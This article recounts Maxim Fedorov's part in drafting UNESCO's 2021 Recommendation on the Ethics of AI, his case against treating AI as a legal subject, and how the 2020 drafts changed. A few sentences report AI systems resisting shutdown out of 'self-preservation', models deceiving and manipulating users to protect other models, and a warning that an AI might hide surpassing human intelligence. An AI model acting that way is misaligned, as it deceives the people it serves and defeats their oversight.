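# Maxim Fedorov of Skoltech and the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

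## Who Fedorov is and how the Recommendation was written

Maxim Fedorov is a Russian computational scientist. In 2020, while working at Skoltech, a research university in Moscow, he was one of the 24 experts who drafted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO's Member States renegotiated the draft in 2021 and adopted it on 23 November. Skoltech (2020) described the planned text as the first global normative instrument on AI ethics, meaning the first set of norms on the subject intended for nearly every government.

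Fedorov's part in the drafting matters mainly because he spoke about it publicly. He argued that nobody should treat an AI system as a subject with standing of its own, and he described what the Russian side had changed in the text. The successive drafts survive, so readers can check his account against them. The Russian state later negotiated over the same text with its own demands, so it is easy to confuse his contributions with those of its delegation.

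### Fedorov and Skoltech

Fedorov came to AI ethics from the natural sciences. According to *Maksim Fedorov*, an undated speaker biography from the Startup Village technology conference, he has a first research degree in physics and mathematics and a higher doctorate in chemistry, and is a corresponding member of the Russian Academy of Sciences (the lower of its two main ranks). His research applies machine learning and supercomputers to chemistry, among other fields. Before moving to Moscow, he led a group at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences in Leipzig. According to a Skoltech page about its AI strategy, he also held a chair in physics at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow and ran a supercomputing centre there.

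The Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech) dates from 2011. It takes only graduate students and teaches in English. In *From Boutique Research Institute to Science Strike Force* (2026), T-invariant, an outlet that covers Russian science and is critical of the authorities, called the old Skoltech a calling card of the thaw under President Dmitry Medvedev. It reported that little of the old institute remains, with 141 of the 358 researchers who worked there in 2021 still affiliated with Skoltech. Alexander Kuleshov, Skoltech's president in 2020, has also left the post, and Skoltech (2026) introduced the chemist Yulia Gorbunova as its new president in April 2026.

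Fedorov's title changed while UNESCO was setting up its expert group. In early March 2020 he was director of Skoltech's Center for Computational and Data-Intensive Science and Engineering. By late April he was also the institute's vice-president for artificial intelligence and mathematical modelling. He also dealt with rules for AI outside UNESCO. Skoltech lists him as a member of the Council of Europe's expert group on AI, an expert "from the Russian side" at the OECD, and a participant in work on international technical standards for trustworthy AI.

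Fedorov's later posts are less well documented. A photo caption from a congress of young scientists in December 2022 names Maxim Fyodorov, rector of Sirius University of Science and Technology, as a speaker on a panel about AI in education (Bogodvid, 2022). The caption gives only his name and post, but given the topic this is very probably the same person. In the summer of 2023 Russia's science ministry made Fedorov acting director of the Kharkevich Institute for Information Transmission Problems, a well-known institute of the Academy of Sciences in Moscow. An open conflict with the staff followed. In T-invariant's *Acting deputy director of IPPI RAS became a scientist* (2024), Andrey Rostovtsev, who plainly sides with the staff, wrote of the "virtual collapse" of a successful institute and of leading scientists who lost their jobs or walked out. The Startup Village biography still lists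 Fedorov as acting director and does not mention the dispute, which came three years after the Recommendation was drafted.

### What a UNESCO recommendation is

UNESCO can set international norms by convention, which binds the states that ratify it, or by recommendation, which is not subject to ratification. *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), the working document the secretariat prepared for the experts' first meeting, explains the procedure for recommendations. The General Conference, UNESCO's highest governing body, formulates principles and norms. It then invites each Member State to take whatever legislative or other steps may be required to apply them at home, in line with that state's constitutional practice. The states then report on what they have done, generally every four years.

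Those reports are the monitoring mechanism, and a state that does nothing faces no penalty. In the published edition of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the General Conference recommends that states apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis".

Governments have reason to spend weeks arguing over the wording of such a document. UNESCO intends its recommendations to influence national laws and practices, and governments do use them. Within a month of the adoption, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia had a national code of AI ethics that was "generally consistent" with the Recommendation, according to TASS's *Lavrov noted Russia's success in promoting AI ethics at UNESCO*. Phrases in the text can later appear in a domestic code or a minister's speech, including phrases that a state would rather have kept out.

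### From the mandate to the adoption

The Recommendation grew out of the work of COMEST, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology, a standing body of independent experts that advises UNESCO. Its 2019 preliminary study of AI ethics was the technical basis for the debate at the General Conference that November. The conference mandated UNESCO's Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, to prepare a recommendation and submit it to the next session, in November 2021.

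Azoulay appointed the Ad Hoc Expert Group (the expert group) in March 2020. It had 24 members from all of UNESCO's regions. Media Rights Agenda, a press-freedom organisation, described them as scientists and professionals with knowledge of both AI and its ethics. They elected Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, as chair, according to Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*. Another member, Amandeep Singh Gill of India, had run the secretariat of a United Nations panel on digital cooperation, according to India Education Diary's *Amandeep Singh Gill appointed on UNESCO Panel*.

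Because of the pandemic, the experts first met online, from 20 to 24 April 2020. In the working document, the secretariat had proposed three "foundational values" (human rights, leaving no one behind, and protection of the environment). It had also passed on a list of fifteen principles from earlier United Nations discussions and attached tables of possible policy actions and a provisional outline of the final text. All three proposed values appear in UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), dated 15 May, which the group produced in about six weeks. A good part of the framework came from UNESCO's own staff, which complicates tracing an idea in the Recommendation to a particular expert.

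The first version then went out for public consultation from June to August 2020. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives the figures on its cover page. More than 800 responses came in online, over 500 people took part in regional meetings, and roughly 500 more attended workshops that partner organisations ran for citizens and other interested parties. Together they produced more than 50,000 comments, or a little over 2,000 for each expert. The group revised its text between August and the beginning of September. The members seem unlikely to have read every comment, and the secretariat, which supported the group throughout, presumably did much of the sorting.

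The revised text is dated 7 September 2020. UNESCO called it the "first draft", which is easy to confuse with the "first version", its name for the May text. The first draft went to governments with a request for comments by the end of the year. Forty-eight of the 193 Member States replied, as did two observers. UNESCO's secretariat worked the comments into the text in January and February 2021, so the text the states negotiated was no longer purely the expert group's.

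UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021), or the rapporteur's report for short, records that negotiation. The meeting took place online from 26 to 30 April and from 21 to 25 June 2021. Around 300 people took part, representing 102 Member States and 49 observers, including the United States, which was not a member of UNESCO at the time. Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait chaired the meeting. At his proposal, the states agreed to discuss only substantive amendments that were highly important to the country proposing them, and to leave aside points of style and issues they had already debated.

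Even so, the first session covered very little of the document. Several of the opening paragraphs stayed in brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording not yet agreed. UNESCO therefore arranged working consultations between the sessions, totalling more than 40 hours on twelve days over three weeks. In them, 130 experts from 70 countries went through paragraphs 26 to 134 and dealt with over 300 amendments. Only the full meeting in June could make decisions. Any state could ask to reopen a point there, and some did, but the meeting mostly approved the paragraphs one by one as the consultations had left them.

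The experts of 2020 had a small role by this stage. According to UNESCO, the expert group's chair explained a disputed passage of the preamble on the relation between ethics and law, and assured the states that nobody meant ethics to replace law. The states still insisted on placing human rights law above ethical principles. The secretariat had told the experts that they would decide what their draft contained, and that the Member States would settle the final text.

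The General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021. It sets out four values, such as living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies, and ten principles, including proportionality, transparency and human oversight. The longest part covers eleven policy areas. The first is ethical impact assessment, a procedure for judging an AI system's effects on people, rights and the environment. Others include data, gender, culture, education, labour and health. The Recommendation gives no single definition of AI, on the grounds that any definition would have to change with the technology.

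### Independent expert or Russian representative?

UNESCO called the members of the expert group "independent experts" in the rapporteur's report, but Fedorov's employer, Skoltech, described him as a representative. Skoltech (2020) announced on 4 March that he would "represent the Russian professional community". In a news item the following month, it referred to 24 independent experts but also called Fedorov the Russian professional community's representative. The page about the institute's AI strategy went further and called him "the representative of the Russian Federation", which means the state.

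UNESCO made the appointment, so its description of the job should count for more than Skoltech's. But it used "independent" in a narrow sense. The secretariat wrote in the working document of April 2020 that the group was "independent when deciding on the content and structure" of the draft. This covers the group's decisions about its text, but leaves open whether a member could hold a post in a government body or consult a ministry. The nearest thing to a rule for individuals is the same document's instruction that each member study the sources and apply "his/her own expertise". UNESCO also warned on the covers of both 2020 texts that they did not necessarily represent the views of Member States.

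Fedorov's close ties to the Russian state predate the expert group. In April 2019 Lavrov told Russia's national commission for UNESCO, the body that links the country's institutions with the agency, that Russia expected to help write a document on AI ethics. TASS reported that he then had the Russian Committee for Bioethics in mind for the work. In November 2019 Fedorov and Kuleshov travelled to the General Conference in a delegation led by the science minister, Mikhail Kotyukov, which also included the culture minister and a deputy foreign minister. The two attended as technical experts, according to Skoltech's *Maxim Fedorov Takes Part in a Debate on the Ethics of AI*. On 21 November Fedorov took part in the debate on the proposed recommendation, in which Russia and 43 other Member States spoke.

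By early March 2020, a new Committee for Artificial Intelligence under the same national commission had taken on the task that Lavrov first gave to the bioethicists. Later sources call it the AI ethics committee. It held its founding meeting at the Foreign Ministry. Kuleshov became its chair and Fedorov its executive secretary. Skoltech wrote that the committee would act as a "mouthpiece" for the Russian expert community, and described Fedorov's role at UNESCO in nearly the same words. The ministry also hosted a later committee meeting, according to the website of Russia's voluntary *AI Ethics Code*, and in December 2021 Lavrov praised the committee as the first of its kind at any national commission for UNESCO.

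The president of Skoltech and one of its vice-presidents, Fedorov, ran the committee that was to voice Russian expert opinion, and Fedorov also sat in the group that wrote the draft. The committee's views very likely reached the expert group through him. It is harder to tell whether the Foreign Ministry's views did too. Neither UNESCO nor Skoltech described any instructions from the ministry, and a founding meeting held at the ministry is weak evidence that there were any.

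Fedorov was not the only member of the group with a government connection. Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, a computer scientist and another member, has advised the Saudi government on AI and belongs to the Shura Council, the country's consultative parliament, according to the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. Her biography there does not date either role, so it is unclear whether she held them during the drafting. Still, when UNESCO picks experts by region for a text that governments will later negotiate, it is quite likely to pick people their governments already know.

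## Fedorov's case against treating AI as a subject

Nearly everything on record about Fedorov's views on AI ethics dates from 2020, and most of it comes from one interview, which Anastasia Tolstukhina conducted for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow foreign-policy think tank. Skoltech's AI strategy page lists the Russian version as published on 30 June 2020, under a title that means "Artificial intelligence is not a Terminator and not a super-being with good intentions". The English version is probably slightly later, because its introduction refers in the past tense to a conference that Fedorov chaired on 1–3 July.

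Few later sources record Fedorov's views. Skoltech lists two articles on AI ethics that he wrote with a colleague, Yury Tsvetkov, in November 2020. In December 2020, Tsvetkov told a Moscow conference that only humans should make the most important decisions, according to MGIMO's *AI Global Dimension* (2021). That fits with what Fedorov had said, but Tsvetkov was speaking for himself. Fedorov's Startup Village biography lists the ethics of AI among his research interests but gives no opinion on it. He may well have changed his mind since 2020, especially about how fast the technology would advance.

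In June 2026 a Russian news agency ran the headline "Fedorov: artificial intelligence cannot be the subject of a crime". The headline refers to Vadim Fedorov, a deputy justice minister, not Maxim Fedorov.

### A tool with no "I"

Fedorov uses the subjectivity of AI to mean treating an AI system as someone with standing or rights. His case against it starts from the claim that technologies are ethically neutral and that people decide whether to use them for good or evil. He told Tolstukhina that AI is "basically a structured piece of code and hardware", with no "I" and nothing mystical about it. Specialists use the name for a stack of technologies that does not even "live" in an individual computer. He mostly blamed journalists and people without a technical education for personifying it.

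The claim that AI is neutral is the weakest part of Fedorov's case. UNESCO took the opposite view in the working document that the expert group received in April 2020, which described AI technologies as "not value-neutral". For example, a program that ranks job applicants by a firm's past hiring will repeat the firm's past preferences, even if nobody using it wants to discriminate. One of Fedorov's own examples also supports UNESCO's view. Drivers follow their sat navs even when the suggested route is not the best one, although nobody has chosen to use the technology for evil.

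His reply comes later in the interview, where he said that the creator of an algorithm, not the algorithm, "dictates our rules and desires". If so, an AI system's values are those its makers put there, deliberately or through carelessness, and his disagreement with UNESCO is largely about wording. In any case, he can drop the claim that AI is neutral and still argue that it is a tool, because a tool can carry its maker's values.

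The claim that AI has no "I" is harder to judge. "Code and hardware" describes what an AI system consists of, but describing a person as cells and chemistry would not settle whether the person has a mind. Fedorov offered no test that a machine could pass or fail. His remark about the stack is more useful. A right needs a holder, and with AI it is unclear whether that would be the program, one running copy of it, or the whole service with its databases and sensors. Anyone who wants to give machines rights has to answer that, whatever they think about consciousness.

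Some Russian scholars and officials have since become less sure that AI is only a tool. In *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition*, Pomozova and Litvak (2025) wrote of AI's "hybrid non-agentic/agentic nature", meaning that it is partly a thing and partly an actor. In June 2026 Ekaterina Larina, a department director at Russia's digital ministry, called AI's possible awareness of its own subjectivity a key risk and said it was already happening, according to APN's *The Digital Ministry Said That Artificial Intelligence Is Gaining Awareness of Its Subjectivity* (2026), which cited the state news agency TASS. Her evidence was news of AI agents acting on their own, partly out of an "instinct of self-preservation". This is weak evidence of an inner life, since a system could resist a shutdown simply because its training rewarded finishing tasks. Although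 Larina had dropped much of Fedorov's premise, she shared his conclusion, calling AI a tool for helping the "full-fledged subjects of law", meaning people.

### Who pays for the damage

Fedorov's argument about liability is better. Tolstukhina asked whether the promoters of robot subjectivity were trying to avoid responsibility, and he answered "Absolutely." If a computer has rights and its errors cause damage, the law punishes the computer, by "pulling the plug or formatting the hard drive". The maker keeps the profit while others bear the damage.

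The argument doesn't depend on whether the machine has a mind. Even if it did, a maker who sold it knowing it was dangerous should still be held liable.

Companies are a counterexample. A company has legal personality, which means it can hold legal rights and duties. It owns property, signs contracts and pays damages. Its shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, but directors who commit fraud remain personally liable. A legislature could likewise give an AI system legal personality and keep its maker liable, so Fedorov's objection would apply only to laws that release the maker from liability.

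In Fedorov's defence, a company has money and people in charge, while an AI system has only what someone gives it. If the law obliges the maker to fund the system's insurance, the maker still pays, and the law could simply make the maker liable. If the maker has no such obligation, a victim who sues the system has no money to collect. Company owners already use separate legal persons to protect their own assets, and AI firms would have the same reason to do so. Fedorov has not proved that legal personality must free makers from liability, but he is right to expect that some would use it for that purpose.

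The usual case for legal personality is also about compensating victims. When a system does something that nobody intended or could have foreseen, a court may find no person at fault, and the victim gets nothing. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. This would compensate victims, provided the robot had a fund to pay from. Holding makers liable without proof of fault would do the same, and seems simpler.

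Recent Russian statements favor human responsibility, for differing reasons. Vadim Fedorov argued that AI cannot be the subject of a crime, meaning a party that criminal law can hold guilty, because despite its autonomy it lacks consciousness and will. RIA Novosti's *AI Cannot Be the Subject of a Crime, Says Deputy Justice Minister* (2026) reported the statement, and the Pskov Information Agency's *AI Cannot Be the Subject of a Crime* (2026) gave his full name. His reasoning is easier to undermine than Maxim Fedorov's argument about liability. Two days later, APN reported Larina's view that AI was already becoming aware of its subjectivity. If she is right, at least half of his premise is false. In *Trustworthiness and Responsibility as the Key Issues of the AI Application*, Trufanova (2025) asked who is responsible for the decisions that people entrust to AI, and framed the matter as keeping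 a "human in the loop of responsibility". The Recommendation also opposes legal personality for AI systems.

Lawmakers can separate rights from liability, although Maxim Fedorov treated the two as inseparable. Many countries have laws against animal cruelty, and when a dog bites someone, the owner pays. He came close to this point himself when he criticised what he saw as an Asian tradition of humanising inanimate objects, citing Japan's worship of tree and mountain spirits. "A person is a person, and a tree is a tree," he said, adding that the two have different rights. If a tree can have rights of some kind, the lack of an "I" does not rule them out for a machine. He could answer that protecting trees benefits people and the environment, while protecting a machine mostly benefits its owner.

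### From robots' rights to "technofascism"

Fedorov told Tolstukhina that a group of states wanted the UNESCO text to present AI as a "quasi-member of society". He warned that giving robots rights could lead to "a sort of technofascism" far worse than any earlier atrocity. In his account, people would start to argue that nobody should hurt an AI and that it needs educating, which would produce a kind of juvenile justice for machines. Robots would then defend robots' rights, and a drone might burn down someone's flat to protect another drone. He said the result would be a "techno-racist regime" controlled by a group of people.

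Fedorov's warning can be read as one about the power of the people who control AI. If robots have no "I", they cannot want rights, so someone else must want them to have rights. Whoever programs a machine would in practice exercise its rights, and a firm with a million machines would have a million sets of rights to use. If the law forbade switching an AI system off, for example, its owner could use that rule against a regulator. Fedorov did not spell this out, but this reading best fits the rest of what he said.

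He also gave no reason why legal standing should lead to violence. Companies have had rights for centuries, and they enforce them in court. The drone is less fanciful than it was in 2020. According to APN, researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses found that AI models tend to deceive users and manipulate them in other ways to protect other models. But this counts against his explanation, because the models did so without having rights, and refusing them legal personality would not stop such behaviour.

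### Ethics by modelling

Fedorov said that Russia was the only country to state clearly that decisions on AI ethics should rest on a scientific approach. He said most representatives of other countries relied on their own opinions, so discussions often sank to a layperson's level even though the members were highly qualified. He wanted "strict logic, models and experiments". He argued that computing power is cheap enough to model millions of scenarios, and that people should draw conclusions only after doing so.

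A model can estimate how many drivers would lose their jobs to self-driving lorries and how many fewer people would die on the roads, but not how many lost jobs a saved life is worth. Fedorov's best reply is that he never proposed using models to decide that, since he called ethical norms "primary" in the same interview. People could agree on norms and then use models to find the rules that serve them. Many disputes about AI policy are really about consequences, and people could use models to settle some of those.

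But the consequences may be hard to model. Skoltech's page on its AI strategy, which Fedorov's office ran, lists "difficulties in predicting the effects" among the features of AI technologies. It also quotes Fedorov as saying that AI based on data is a closed system, which analyses only what is already known and can accumulate errors. Citing Copernicus's break with Ptolemy's astronomy, he concluded that nobody should trust such a system to judge new knowledge. A model of society fitted to past data would have much the same weakness. Fedorov cited no model or experiment for his own forecast of technofascism.

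Fedorov wanted ethical norms first, then rules of behaviour and technical standards based on those norms. The wording of a non-binding text therefore mattered a great deal to him, because any mention of AI subjectivity in it could later become a "reference point".

In practice the two kinds of work overlapped. Fedorov was already helping with standards for the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). According to MGIMO, Viveka Bonde of the ISO told the December 2020 conference about a technical report on the ethical and social concerns around AI, due in autumn 2021, when UNESCO's Member States were also to vote. Jan Kleijssen of the Council of Europe objected there that courts do not use ethical standards to protect people, because the standards are not binding. Putting ethics first therefore leaves a period in which people have little protection. Fedorov could reply that states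 that cannot agree on norms are unlikely to agree on a binding law.

### Strong AI, "if at all"

In 2020 Fedorov expected "strong" AI, a system with general abilities like a person's, in 50 to 100 years, "if at all". Existing AI was "weak", built for particular tasks. He complained that high-level committees were discussing threats that did not exist and would not exist soon, and so missed real ones. He saw the reaction to the coronavirus as a similar case, in which people made emotional decisions that did more harm than they prevented.

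The forecast was not unusual at the time, but it now looks far too long. *Horizons of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Russian study of what AI will look like in ten years, has a chapter on elements of artificial general intelligence (AGI), another name for strong AI. According to APN, Dmitry Chernyshenko, a deputy prime minister, said in June 2026 that the human mind was no longer the only one on the planet, and probably no longer the strongest. That October Ivan Oseledets, head of the AI research institute AIRI, told Sklyuev (2026), in *Ivan Oseledets*, that Russia's school of mathematics and physics was turning to building models, including strong AI. Fedorov could object that people still disagree about what counts as strong AI, but the Russian scientists and officials who take it seriously no longer talk about it arriving at the end of the century.

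His remark that the field had seen no "qualitative breakthroughs" is also out of date. In 2020 he listed image recognition, navigation and better sensors as its achievements, and hoped that AI would help chemists search the vast number of possible compounds for new medicines and materials. By June 2026 AI was helping to create new knowledge, according to the physicist Alexander Sergeev in Ferra.ru's *Russian Scientist Describes AI's New Role in Scientific Discoveries* (2026). In his account, scientists set the task, steer the work and reach new results together with the system, rather than using it as an ordinary tool.

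The shorter timescale also weakens Fedorov's complaint about distraction. PIR Center's *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of International Security* (2025) describes a seminar at which Yulia Tseshkovskaya of the centre's advisory board warned that an AI system might hide that it had surpassed human intelligence, then improve itself faster than people could react. In 2020 Fedorov would probably have called this a fairy tale. He set such scenarios aside on the grounds that nothing of the kind would exist in the near future, and he can no longer rely on that. But the dangers he called real remain. People still defer to algorithms, and makers can more easily blame the machine as AI agents do more on their own.

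## What Fedorov said the Russian side changed, checked against the 2020 drafts

In his interview with Tolstukhina, Fedorov also said that "we", the Russian side, had removed "inserts" about AI as a "quasi-member of society" from the expert group's agenda. He said "we" had also suggested changing "relationships" between people and AI to "interactions", and had prevailed over some foreign colleagues who objected. He has also claimed that Russia alone insisted on a scientific approach.

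Fedorov gave the interview by the end of June 2020, after the experts had finished the first version and before they began revising it into the first draft. Any change he reported as complete should therefore appear in the May text. Wording that first appears in September can at most be a later result of the same arguments.

The table compares the main wording of four texts, with paragraph numbers in brackets: UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), which the secretariat gave the experts in April; UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020); the first draft that UNESCO sent to governments; and the text that UNESCO adopted in 2021.

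| | Working document, April 2020 | First version, May 2020 | First draft, September 2020 | Adopted text, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | Trade union text: machines keep "the legal status of tools" | No "legal personality" for an AI system (94) | AI systems "should not be given legal personality themselves" (68) | Same words (68) |
| People and AI | "Human–AI interaction" | "Interactions" (1c), "interaction" (21, 62) | "Human-robot interactions" (123), but also "diversity in relationships" (124) | "Human-robot interactions" (125), "diversity" alone (126) |
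| Science | Researchers should follow "high scientific and professional standards" | Nothing on the scientific basis of AI methods (26) | "Rigorous scientific foundations" (26) | Same words (26) |

### "Quasi-members of society"

The phrase "quasi-member" does not appear in either of the 2020 drafts, or in the proposals and tables of principles in the April working document. UNESCO took twelve of those principles from the 2019 study by its advisory body COMEST, and none of the twelve gives AI any standing of its own. COMEST's principle on autonomy called for human control "at all times", although a note beside the principle warned that human control could sometimes be harmful.

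The working document given to the experts did include the opposite idea. In it, UNESCO summarised a survey of AI ethics guidelines, which had found disagreement over whether to hold AI accountable "in a human-like manner" or to hold only humans responsible. A footnote mentioned that New Zealand law recognises the Whanganui River as a legal entity with rights and obligations. UNESCO cited the river in support of protecting the environment, but an expert could also have used it as a precedent for non-human rights. The reading list included the 2017 ethical guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. Fedorov named Japan when he criticised the humanising of objects, so the phrase may have come from there, but this is only a guess.

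UNESCO's provisional outline contained only headings and numbered blanks, so the experts had no draft to amend. If a passage about quasi-members ever existed, it must have been written and removed in the weeks before 15 May. UNESCO did not publish the group's discussions from that time.

Fedorov may not have meant a passage of text. "Inserts" suggests wording, but "agenda" suggests a list of topics. The May text would look the same whether the experts had struck out a whole paragraph, someone had raised the idea once and dropped it, or nobody had seriously proposed it. The phrase is unusual enough that Fedorov probably heard or read it somewhere, so there probably was some proposal of this kind. The drafts don't show how much support it had.

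In May the experts left the phrase out, and in paragraph 94 of the first version they also opposed giving AI systems legal personality. In paragraph 27 they wrote that it should always be possible to attribute responsibility to a person or to an "existing legal entity". The word "existing" rules out attributing it to a new kind of entity, such as an "electronic person".

Fedorov's claim isn't quite about legal personality, though, since a country could deny care robots that status and still treat them as members of the household.

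The ban on legal personality also doesn't look like a specifically Russian contribution. Others had written much the same before Fedorov joined the group, and UNESCO collected several examples in the working document:

- COMEST wrote in its 2017 report on robots that dignity belongs to human beings, "not to machines or robots". It placed ethical responsibility on the designer, manufacturer, seller, user and state.
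- UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, wanted machines to remain tools in law. It also wanted a ban on attributing responsibility to robots.
- The World Economic Forum held that responsibility for an AI's decisions "should never be delegated to the AI".

In paragraph 94 the experts wrote that responsibility "should not be delegated to an AI system". Their wording is so close to the World Economic Forum's that they probably worked from UNESCO's table. Fedorov didn't claim to have written the ban, and he told Tolstukhina that most countries opposed the subjectivity of AI. If he was right, the ban would very likely have gone in without him.

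The experts kept the ban in September, but they also added the word "non-humans", which Fedorov had reason to dislike. In May they had written of harmonious coexistence "between humans and the natural environment" (15). In the first draft this became coexistence "between humans, non-humans, and the natural environment" (24). "Non-humans" almost certainly meant animals, but it could also cover robots. Fedorov was in the group when it added the word, which was replaced after the group had finished its draft. The adopted text has "other living beings", which excludes machines.

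### From "relationships" to "interactions"

The first version fits Fedorov's account of this change. The experts wrote of "interactions between AI systems and human beings" (1c) and of people's "long-term interaction" with AI systems (62), but never used the word "relationship".

However, "interaction" was already the usual word. In the working document, UNESCO quoted an OECD and G20 principle that people should be aware of "their interactions with AI systems". "Relationship" in that document refers to ties among people, or between people and animals or the environment. In 2017, COMEST had asked whether social robots would enrich "our relationships" or standardise them, and it too seems to have meant relationships between people. An expert drafting from these materials would have written "interactions" without prompting from Fedorov.

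There could still have been a real dispute. Someone who studies companion robots for lonely people might insist that the owner has a relationship with the machine, at least from the owner's side. On that view, "interaction" would leave out what needs regulating. Fedorov objected to "relationship" because it covers every kind of relationship people can have with each other. He warned that some countries might next legalise marriage to sex dolls, and that people would then ask for church weddings.

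In September the experts added several paragraphs about robots. In two of them they used "interactions" for people's dealings with robots and "relationships" for those between people, as Fedorov wanted. They asked governments for guidelines on "human-robot interactions and their impact on human-human relationships" (123), and they drew the same contrast in a paragraph on labour research (117). Elsewhere in the first draft they wrote of a patient's relationships with family and staff (119), and of relationships between teachers and students (105). This consistency suggests that someone was checking the choice of words.

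The exception is paragraph 124, where the experts wrote that human-robot interactions should respect certain values, including "the promotion of diversity in relationships". They may have meant that a robot should not favour one kind of human family or friendship over another. But the phrase could also mean that this diversity should include relationships with robots, which is what Fedorov feared. He may have missed the phrase, read it in the first sense, or argued against it and lost. The adopted text (paragraph 126) has only "the promotion of diversity", so "in relationships" was removed after the experts handed over their draft.

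Fedorov also wanted the border between AI and people defined "very clearly". The September text partly did this by adding two points that were not in the May version. In paragraph 125 the experts gave users a right to know whether they are dealing with a living being or with an AI system that imitates one. In paragraph 126 they asked governments to raise awareness of anthropomorphisation, the habit of describing AI systems in human terms, "including in the language used to mention them". The second point closely matches Fedorov's complaint about journalists who personify AI, although he didn't claim credit for it. The Member States kept both points and added that users should be able to refuse such an interaction and ask for a human (paragraph 127).

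The experts also left the boundary between humans and AI open in another passage. In May they wrote that AI could, in the long term, challenge humans' special sense of "experience and consciousness", but that "this is not yet the case" (1b). In September they replaced "consciousness" with "agency" and removed the statement that this was not yet the case (2c). Fedorov, who thought AI had no "I", would presumably have welcomed the first change but not the second. The adopted text keeps the September wording, apart from a small grammatical correction.

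### The scientific basis

Paragraph 26 of the first version sets three conditions for choosing an AI method. The method should be desirable and proportional to its aim, should not excessively infringe the document's basic values, and should suit the context. In the first draft, the experts added to the third condition that the method "should be based on rigorous scientific foundations".

They used similar words in two other places. Future developments in AI should rest on "rigorous scientific research" (112), and so should the method for ethical impact assessment that UNESCO was to develop (131a). They also added a clause to the preamble calling for "sound scientific research as well as ethical analysis" to guide the development and use of AI. None of this is in the May text. The Member States kept the wording of paragraph 26 and the preamble, but in the paragraph on future developments they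 asked for research that is "rigorous and independent" (110).

These additions fit Fedorov's account less well than they first seem to. He wanted science to guide ethical decisions, whereas paragraph 26 concerns AI methods. Under that paragraph, a government that wants to use software to identify criminals by their faces would have to show that faces reveal criminality. This test would usefully rule out many unfounded uses of AI, but it doesn't tell the government how to settle an ethical question.

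The paragraph on ethical impact assessment comes closer to what Fedorov wanted, because it concerns how people judge an AI system. So does a neighbouring paragraph, in which the experts asked UNESCO to strengthen "research- and evidence-based analysis" of AI ethics policies (131d). But the experts never required governments to run models and experiments before deciding, which Fedorov had urged. In the preamble they put ethical analysis beside scientific research without making one depend on the other.

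Paragraph 113 of the first draft, also new in September, sounds more like Fedorov than any other passage, though he didn't mention it. In it, the experts discussed the use of AI in "traditionally model-driven disciplines" and wanted scientists to make sure that conclusions from "data-driven approaches" are robust. Fedorov worked in one of those disciplines and had warned elsewhere that AI based on data can accumulate errors. But plenty of physicists and chemists would say the same, and one of them could easily have suggested the paragraph during the consultation.

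Comparing drafts can't test his statement that Russia was "the only country" to insist on science, because a draft doesn't record who kept silent in a meeting. The statement is also odd because UNESCO had made up the group of independent experts, not countries. Others had asked for evidence before. COMEST wrote in 2017 that the effects of social robots on human relationships needed scientific evaluation in medicine and education. In May the experts called for research on local labour markets (52) and on the long-term effects of living with AI (62). Perhaps Fedorov meant that nobody else wanted a scientific method for the ethics itself, which is a stricter demand and one that he could well have been alone in making.

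### Who wrote the changes

The drafts are unsigned, so a phrase that fits Fedorov's account could have come from him, from one of the other 23 experts, from the secretariat or, in the September draft, from one of the thousands of comments on the May text.

The order of events slightly supports what Fedorov said about science. He said it before the September wording existed, so he can't have fitted his story to it. By contrast, the first version already existed when he spoke about "interactions", so he could have described its wording as a victory after the fact. The experts used "rigorous scientific" three times in September and never in May, which looks like the result of a deliberate push. Fedorov is a good candidate for having made it, since he was on record with a similar demand about two months earlier, but a few determined commenters could also have done so.

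Some changes that Fedorov would have liked came after the expert group had finished. In May the experts wanted someone to be accountable for the "decisions and behaviour" of AI systems (94). In September they changed this to "outcomes and behaviour" (68), and the adopted text says "outcomes and the functioning". Each change makes AI sound less like a person. The last one came in 2021, so Fedorov did not make it as a member of the group. Russia's delegates may have made it, but so may another government or an editor in the secretariat who disliked the phrasing. Since other people were moving the text in the same direction, a change that matches Fedorov's views is only weak evidence that he wrote it.

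It is also unclear whom Fedorov meant by "we". In some sentences of the interview he plainly meant Russia, but when he said that "we have managed to remove" the quasi-members, he could have meant Russia, Russia and its allies, or the whole expert group. The claim is more modest and easier to believe if he meant the whole group.

Fedorov credited Russia's new AI committee with helping to "define the main focus areas for our working group". If he meant UNESCO's expert group, the working document gives little support for this. The secretariat had already proposed much of the framework. Its reading list covered sources from 27 countries, including five documents from Japan and one from Russia, the 2019 national AI strategy. The committee could still have influenced what Fedorov chose to argue about.

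The group's working texts from April and May 2020, with the experts' comments on them, would settle most of this, and the other members' memories might too. The most useful witness would be one of the colleagues who wanted to keep "relationships", because that person would have no reason to exaggerate Fedorov's part.

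## What Russia asked for in the 2021 negotiations, and what followed

In 2021 the Russian government took over from the experts and argued about the text directly. The rapporteur, Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, named Russia in nine of the 37 paragraphs of her report for UNESCO and Iran in ten, three of which also concern Russia. She attributed requests or comments on the text to only five other states: Britain, Singapore, Japan, Poland and Morocco.

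Her report probably makes Russia look less successful than it was. A delegation that got its way had little reason to ask her to note its concern, and she did not say who proposed most of the amendments. Sometimes she did not name a state even when it was the only one making a request, as when "one Member State" wanted more about the effects of AI on peace, security and stability.

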